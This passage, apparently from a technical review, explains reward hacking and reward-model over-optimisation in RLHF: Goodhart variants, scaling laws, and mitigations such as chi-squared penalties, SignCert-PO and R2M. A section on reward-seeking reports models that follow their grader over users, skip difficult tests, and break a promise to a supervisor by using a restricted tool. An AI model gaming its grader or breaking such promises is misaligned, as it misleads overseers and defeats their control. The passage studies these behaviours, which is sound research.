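Starting from a correlation also makes it possible to bound the damage. Put both rewards on a scale where they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then $\rho$ times the true reward, where $\rho$ is the correlation, plus a remainder that has no correlation with the true reward. A new policy can raise the average of that remainder only so far, depending on how much it differs from the reference policy. Any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward:

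$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the changes in average reward, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - 1)^2$ over the reference policy's responses. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes a very rare response common. When the policy switches to always giving B, $\chi^2$ is 2 and, by the formula, the true reward can fall by at most 0.29 standard deviations. It actually falls by 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that penalising chi-squared divergence can prevent reward hacking more effectively than the usual KL penalty.

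### Selecting for luck

Neither definition explains why optimisation would find the bad switches. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants, and a single failure can involve several.

The regressional variant needs nothing stranger than measurement noise. Suppose a reward model's score $S$ is the response's true quality $V$ plus independent noise $E$, and that both follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. If a response scores $s$ and has quality $v$, the noise must have been $s - v$. The probability density of $v$, given the score, is therefore proportional to

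$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2} - \frac{(s-v)^2}{2\sigma_E^2}\right)$$

This is again a normal distribution, so its mean lies at its peak, where $v/\sigma_V^2 = (s-v)/\sigma_E^2$. Solving for $v$ gives the shrinkage formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\; s$$

When quality and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 4 implies an expected true score of 2 and expected noise of 2. High-scoring responses are worse on average than their scores suggest because selection favours responses whose noise happened to be positive.

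Stronger selection widens the gap between proxy score and quality. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 10 responses has an average proxy score of about 2.2 and an average quality of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap more than doubles, but so does quality.

This variant alone can't make the true reward fall. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher score always implies higher expected quality. Even if the noise had nine times the variance of quality, a score of 4 would imply an expected quality of 0.4, which is still above average. Quality doesn't have to be normally distributed either. Expected quality never decreases with the score if the noise is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, which the normal distribution has and heavy-tailed distributions don't. A developer who faced only this problem should keep optimising,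 but expect quality to be lower than the scores.

The over-optimised summaries did get worse, so something else was happening. In the causal variant, a feature correlates with quality without causing it, as length often does. Once the policy starts adding words just to make responses longer, length stops predicting quality, even if the reward model was right about the responses in its training data.

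In the extremal variant, scores fall outside the usual range, where a relationship that held among ordinary responses may no longer hold. The garbled summary of the gymnastics post is a clear example. Quality can fall in such regions through two mechanisms, one that depends on what the proxy leaves out and another that depends on the size of its rarest errors.

### Qualities the proxy leaves out

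*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of self-driving cars rewarded for their average speed as a proxy for good traffic flow. The cars could raise their average speed by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. Drivers stuck behind them would lose time, which matters for traffic flow but isn't part of the reward.

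*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses a general version of this problem. The true reward depends on several features of the world that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them. Suppose an answer has room for 100 words. The policy uses $a$ words for explanation and $b$ for necessary warnings, with diminishing returns to each, so the true reward is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$. The reward model has learned to score only the explanation, so its score is $\sqrt{a}$.

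| Words of explanation | Words of warning | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moving words from warnings to explanation helps at first, because the answer began with too little explanation. After 50 words, each added word of explanation is worth less than the word of warning it replaces. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward ends up below where it started. This happens even though the example has no noise and the reward model measures its target quality without error.

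How far the true reward falls depends on how much the neglected quality matters when it becomes scarce. If the true reward were $\log a + \log b$, it would fall without limit as the warnings disappeared. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete proxy can similarly drive the true reward arbitrarily low. Skalse and colleagues point out that the proof requires diminishing returns, and that each further improvement in one feature must require a larger sacrifice of the others. Where features don't compete, leaving one out may be harmless, as in the example of the robot's kitchen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that letting the designer update the proxy over time can lead to better outcomes. This is consistent with the Pong example, where feedback had to continue as the policy changed.

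### Rare, large errors

Noise can also make the true reward fall if the noise's distribution has the wrong shape. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model measures it perfectly for 999 responses in every 1,000 and adds 10 points to the remaining one, regardless of its quality. This model would rank at least 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. Suppose a developer then keeps only the responses that score above a threshold.

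| Threshold | Share of responses kept | Average quality of those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.1 |

Moderate selection raises average quality. But as the threshold rises, excellent responses soon become rarer than scoring errors, and by a threshold of 4 nearly everything left is an ordinary response with a mistaken score, so average quality has come back down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted curves to this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

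Heavy-tailed error also has this effect, without needing any single special value. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a level $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. When the error has a heavy tail and quality doesn't, the most extreme scores come almost entirely from error.

One might expect the KL penalty to stop a policy from seeking such responses out, since they are so unusual. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it need not. Take a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but, with a small probability $q$, gives a response scoring above $t$. If the reference policy gives such responses with probability $p$, the KL divergence between the two is at most $q \log(q/p)$. With $q = 0.001$ and $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, these responses alone contribute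 1,000 points to the average score. What this costs in divergence depends on the tail:

- If $p = e^{-t}$, an exponential tail, the KL divergence is about 1,000.
- If $p = t^{-3}$, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.03.

With a heavy tail, a policy can gain an enormous score with a negligible penalty at any ordinary value of $\beta$. It still gives much the same responses as before 99.9% of the time, so its true reward hardly improves, and can fall if the extreme responses are bad. Choosing a larger $t$ and a smaller $q$ raises the average score without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The chi-squared divergence of the heavy-tailed policy is about a trillion, so a penalty on that measure would penalise it heavily.

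Real reward models are probably not this bad. Kwa and colleagues searched for responses with extreme scores and found that the reward models they examined had tails consistent with light-tailed error. They also proved that when error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true reward. But independence is a demanding condition. If a reward model overrates long or flattering responses, its error depends on the kind of response, and a policy can produce more of that kind.

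Optimisation is also much more sensitive to overestimates than to underestimates. When a reward model scores a good response too low, the policy misses a chance to improve, but when it scores a bad response too high, training pushes the policy towards that response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that overly optimistic rewards account for most of the examples that Krakovna and colleagues collected. Their method for repairing rewards uses this asymmetry. It starts from a hand-written reward and learns a correction from people's comparisons between the behaviour that reward produces and the behaviour of a reference policy. Where the original reward conflicts with people's choices, the method favours lowering the score of the behaviour they rejected over raising the score of the one they chose. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn a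 good policy than methods that learned a reward from scratch.

### Policies that model the grader

None of the cases so far require the policy to know how its reward arises. Training reinforces responses that score well, and some of them score well by mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant applies when an agent knows about the proxy and aims at it for reasons of its own. For a long time this seemed to describe people gaming a measure, such as students preparing for a test, better than language models, but there is now some evidence that reinforcement learning can push models towards this behaviour.

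*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, which is whatever scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a coding model may have picked up the habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave well for as long as its grader rewards good behaviour.

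That makes reward-seeking hard to observe, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the two agree. The researchers' solution was to change what the model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic articles, memos and papers. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Neither style is better, so the choice shows whose preference the model follows:

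$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The first term is how often the model's code has feature $f$ when the documents describe a grader $G$ that rewards it and another authority $D$ that wants the opposite. The second term is the same rate when $G$ and $D$ swap preferences. A positive difference means the model's code follows the grader's preference more often than $D$'s.

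The method depends on the two authorities having conflicting preferences. In early trials described in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers gave models a belief about only one authority. Models trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed a fictional European law on coding style, reasoning that the leadership would endorse it. On a set of short Python tasks where the preferences conflicted, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was meant to please.

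The researchers then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. The gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

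A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish its task without the tool. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on which grader the documents described than the early version's did.

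Højmark and colleagues also found that training a model to cheat on tests makes it more responsive to graders in general. After such training, the average grader gap in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, but it had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

These results are better evidence of what capability training can do than of how the released version of o3 behaves. They come mainly from coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The grader in the documents automatically scored checkable tasks, so the experiments don't test a reward model fitted to many people's preferences. If a policy did come to model such a reward model, it could work out what the reward model scores highly instead of having to find errors by chance. Correcting the errors might not remove this tendency because, as Højmark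 and colleagues warn, further training may change a model's beliefs about its grader without changing its underlying preferences.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Whether a habit spreads in training depends on how common it is at the start and how much better than average it scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation for this from population genetics. The model's developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict what happened during training, and that adding the behaviour's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. In the simplest equation of this kind, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds grows at a rate proportional to its advantage. A habit found in one response in 1,000 then takes about as long to reach half of all responses as to go from half to 999 in 1,000, so it can look negligible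 for much of the run.

The Beam developers also derive that average reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, so learning stops when all the responses score alike. In this equation, spread caused by the reward model's mistakes changes the policy as much as spread caused by differences in quality.

On this account, reward-seeking has an unusual advantage because it can help in any environment that has a grader, whereas a trick for one kind of test helps only on that kind. *Physics of RL*, which works through a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, diverse enough training can produce reward-seeking even when the initial probability of reasoning about reward is very low.

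Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, generalises such arguments with Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is awkward for developers, who usually vary training tasks to keep a policy from learning narrow tricks.

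There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find the effect. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, but it does show that reinforcement learning against a grader doesn't always produce a measurable tendency to please it.

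## How much optimisation can one reward model bear, and what raises the limit?

Developers who train against a reward model need to know how far they can optimise before the true reward starts to fall. Measuring that point directly is expensive because people would have to judge many responses at many stages of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a second, larger reward model. Most later work on the question copies this design.

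### Measuring the rise and fall

The stand-in, or gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. They set zero at the starting policy's average gold score and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

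One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Results for a single prompt jump about a good deal, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score is approximately

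$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. Each method has its own fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Gao and colleagues put the $\beta$ term down mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

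The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

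If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. These values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are illustrative, not measured.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Ten samples per prompt give 72% of the greatest possible gain, and stopping at 100 loses almost none of it. The gold score would fall back to zero only at about 200 billion samples per prompt, so best-of-n rarely does serious damage under these numbers.

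Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, and the position of the peak is more sensitive to the coefficients. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 moves it to 20.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of their best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, before running the experiment up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold scores well. Their reinforcement-learning formula has an obvious flaw, an infinite slope near the start, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer who watches only the proxy score therefore can't tell when the gold score has passed its peak.

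### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and approximately logarithmically with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. These trends can be used to predict a larger reward model's peak gold score from smaller ones.

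More data also helped, though the coefficients did not follow as clear a rule. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, which gives a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on unseen pairs to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The exact threshold is specific to this set-up, but a developer who divides a small dataset among several reward models could leave each one below a similar threshold.

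Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and these policies were too weak to infer their grader's behaviour.

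The KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. It made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given KL divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Like early stopping, the penalty could keep a policy from going past the peak. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, already limits each update, and that limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

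KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning may be well past the peak for best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

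The gold model makes mistakes too. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 responses explained that a pothole is "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model gave this 0.55, more than it gave the sponge answer, so this kind of experiment counts it as an improvement. The proxies and the gold model were all built on GPT-3 models, so they may well share some errors. If so, people would notice a decline sooner than the curves suggest.

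Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. For example, if a robot hand only appears to grasp a ball and fools the people judging it, a gold model trained on their judgements would give it full marks.

The experiment also does not test the effect of pooling, because the gold model ranks every pair by one consistent set of preferences, leaving no disagreement between annotators. The over-optimisation in the experiment comes entirely from learning those preferences imperfectly, and giving each group of people its own reward model would not remove that source of error.

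OpenAI's earlier summarisation project offers some reassurance because real human judgements there rose and fell in the same way, although the researchers did not fit these curves to them.

### Newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design at a larger scale to look for the rule for data that the 2022 study had failed to find. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving up to 300,000 comparisons.

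They begin with a simplified theory in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two things then limit how far a policy can improve on the starting average. One is the KL divergence $K$ it may use. For any positive number $t$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes this bound as small as possible, namely $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit is information. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those it has evidence on. The same kind of argument, with the logarithm of their number in place of $K$, completes the bound:

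$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. The formula explains why the gain at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence. It also implies that adding data raises the limit slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger budget risks over-optimisation and a smaller one wastes data.

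A law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, and it held for noisy labels, all three proxy sizes and two ways of optimising. The theory only bounds the best achievable gain, though, and does not predict how steeply the true reward falls once a developer over-optimises. The labels also came from a reward model again, not from people.

The fall in gold score also appears with newer training algorithms. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies to summarise Reddit posts with Dr.GRPO, a variant of a widely used method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then dropped. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses sank towards 50%, the accuracy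 of random guessing.

The peak came at a KL of 100 in one experiment and below 10 in an illustration based on another, so a single "safe" KL value would mean little. Some imperfect proxies produce no peak at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among responses at the time of use, which distinguishes steady improvement, the familiar rise and fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. A proxy's errors matter when they favour the responses that optimisation makes more common. A proxy that overrates every response by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it still ranks them correctly.

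### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact formula for the best policy under the standard objective. Read backwards, that formula means that any policy implies a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

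In this formula, $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels $c(x)$, because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, so training needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Over-optimisation also occurs with direct alignment algorithms. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the results against the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, they often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest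 model got worse almost immediately. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form used for the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they aren't enough to determine which formula describes it.

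Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparison data that fit many different policies. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory judgements, where one annotator prefers the first response to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest when training treats these two responses equally. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them achieves that, but so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third response, which no annotator saw. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so a great many unseen responses could gain probability in this way. A pooled dataset in which people contradict one another contains this kind of conflict.

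They also tried a correction for length, which changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Fresh comparisons between rounds

The most direct repair is to stop training from time to time, ask people about the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. The early Pong experiments had already suggested this. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much it should help. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers $d/k$, so the gains add up to

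$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and the total distance set to the point where the reward from a single round would peak, one round gives a reward of 1.36 and two rounds give 2.30. Going from nine rounds to ten adds only 0.14.

This calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances, measured as square roots of KL divergence, add. It can't hold for arbitrarily short rounds, because it predicts that the reward keeps growing as rounds get shorter. That prediction comes from the infinite slope at the start of the curve, the part that Gao and colleagues trust least. Retraining also doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it doesn't reduce ordinary noise in the scores. It may not remove the errors that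 the policy exploits, either. Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often come to share blind spots instead of losing them.

The main drawback is that every round needs new human judgements. Choosing the comparisons carefully can reduce how many are needed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do this when repairing a hand-written reward. In each round they ask about the behaviour that the latest corrected version produces, so the questions target the ways the policy is currently exploiting the reward. They tested this on control tasks such as driving, not on language models. Fresh labels also can't correct errors that annotators make consistently, such as a preference for flattery.

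### Changing how training uses the scores

Another option is to keep the reward model but change how much the policy relies on it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which adjusts the reliance on each response's score separately.

In their training method, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each one. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. The reward model's last layer computes a score by multiplying an internal summary of the response, $h_j$, by a list of weights, $w$, and adding a constant. The advantage is therefore $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where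 $\bar h$ is the group's average summary. Changing the weights by a vector of length $\tau$ can change the advantage by at most $\tau\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert$, which means that the smallest change able to flip the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. A response with $\Delta_j = 2\epsilon$ keeps half its influence. If $\Delta_j$ is below $\epsilon$, the factor is negative and the response's effect on training is reversed. The extra calculation takes almost no time and needs neither the reward model's training data nor a second reward model.

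The table gives the percentage of comparisons with a human-written reference response that each policy won, according to the gold model.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
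| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

Ordinary training improved results on every summarisation task but worsened them on both instruction-following tasks. SignCert-PO made a large difference only where ordinary training had gone badly. On summarisation, it also ended with a higher gold score than ordinary training reached at its peak, so stopping ordinary training at the best moment would not have matched it. SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker, the gold score collapsed with either method.

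These results somewhat overstate how well every method in the comparison would work in practice, because the researchers chose each one's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer training on real preferences can't measure. SignCert-PO also targets fragile scores. If a reward model strongly and consistently overrates long answers, their advantages may be hard to flip, and SignCert-PO would then barely change them.

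### A reward model that follows the policy

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to get the benefit of retraining without new labels. Their system, R2M, feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model along with the text of each response. After every training step, it updates only the small part of the reward model that reads these activations and produces the score. It trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating them as preferred and rejected. Because responses become more alike late in training, a second term in the loss spreads the scores for each prompt's responses further apart.

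With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, ordinary training raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 22.9% to 29.5%. Adding R2M raised it to 35.6%, with shorter answers. Updating only the scoring layer, without using the policy's activations, gave 32.0%. On Reddit summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

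That last figure is the most surprising, because the reward model was learning from its own rankings. If it wrongly gives the top score to a flattering answer, the update reinforces the error. The gain in accuracy suggests that such errors did not dominate here, but the design does not prevent them. Huang and colleagues also report that R2M moved the policy further from its starting point than ordinary training did, which they read as a sign that the reward model could withstand more optimisation. A win rate at the end of training is only indirect evidence for that, since it does not show where the peak lies.

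### Removing known biases

A developer who knows that a reward model favours length can try to remove that preference. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to remove such biases without naming them in advance. Their reward model represents each response as a list of non-negative factors and scores it by a weighted sum of those factors, using a shared list of non-negative weights. Training favours solutions in which most factors and weights are close to zero. This is meant to remove the weight from features that only sometimes accompany good answers and keep it on those that reliably matter.

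On test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 0.123. Accuracy on ordinary preference data also rose, from 68.8% to 74.2% with 40,000 training examples. The advantages were largest when there was little data or many labels were wrong.

Unusually, Duan and colleagues had people evaluate a trained policy. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, one from the trained policy and one from the same policy before reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. On average they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of cases and the earlier policy's in 31%. The sample is small, and the experts differed, with one split 52% to 42% and the other 50% to 20%. The test suggests that training helped, but it does not show that the new reward model did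 better than an ordinary one would have, because the comparison was with the policy before reinforcement learning. Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. One of the two policies they trained improved on general knowledge questions but fell from 72.5% to 60.7% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

### When one bias replaces another

Fixing one reward bias may lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this effect in *Reward Bias Substitution* and demonstrate it with a simple length penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and using four random seeds for each setting.

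| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two things would have called it a success. But factual accuracy fell and stated confidence rose, though by little compared with the loss of accuracy. Neither changed when the model was trained without the penalty, which points to the penalty as the cause. Flattery did not change measurably. Some of the accuracy loss may come from having less room to answer, not from a new preference for sounding sure. The penalty's effect matters in practice because the Rufus-Air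 training recipe combines the same family of reward models with a length penalty.

In an illustrative calculation of how substitution can happen, length and confidence are each normally distributed across the starting policy's answers, with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds one point per standard deviation of either. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy shifts each feature by its own reward weight plus the other feature's weight times the correlation between them. The next step is to remove the reward for length.

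| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in confidence before the fix | Shift in confidence after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If longer answers tend to hedge more, length and confidence are negatively correlated. In that case the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and removing it doubles the shift towards confidence. If the correlation is positive, the same fix to the same reward model makes the policy less overconfident.

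The outcome therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, as Lamparth and colleagues prove. Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies for which every such test gives the same result, even if the testers know the true reward of each response. After training, one policy is a clean success, one improves but picks up another bias, one swaps the old bias for a new one without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. They also prove that testers can tell these cases apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the repair, provided they measure the true reward and every other feature that might be exploited.

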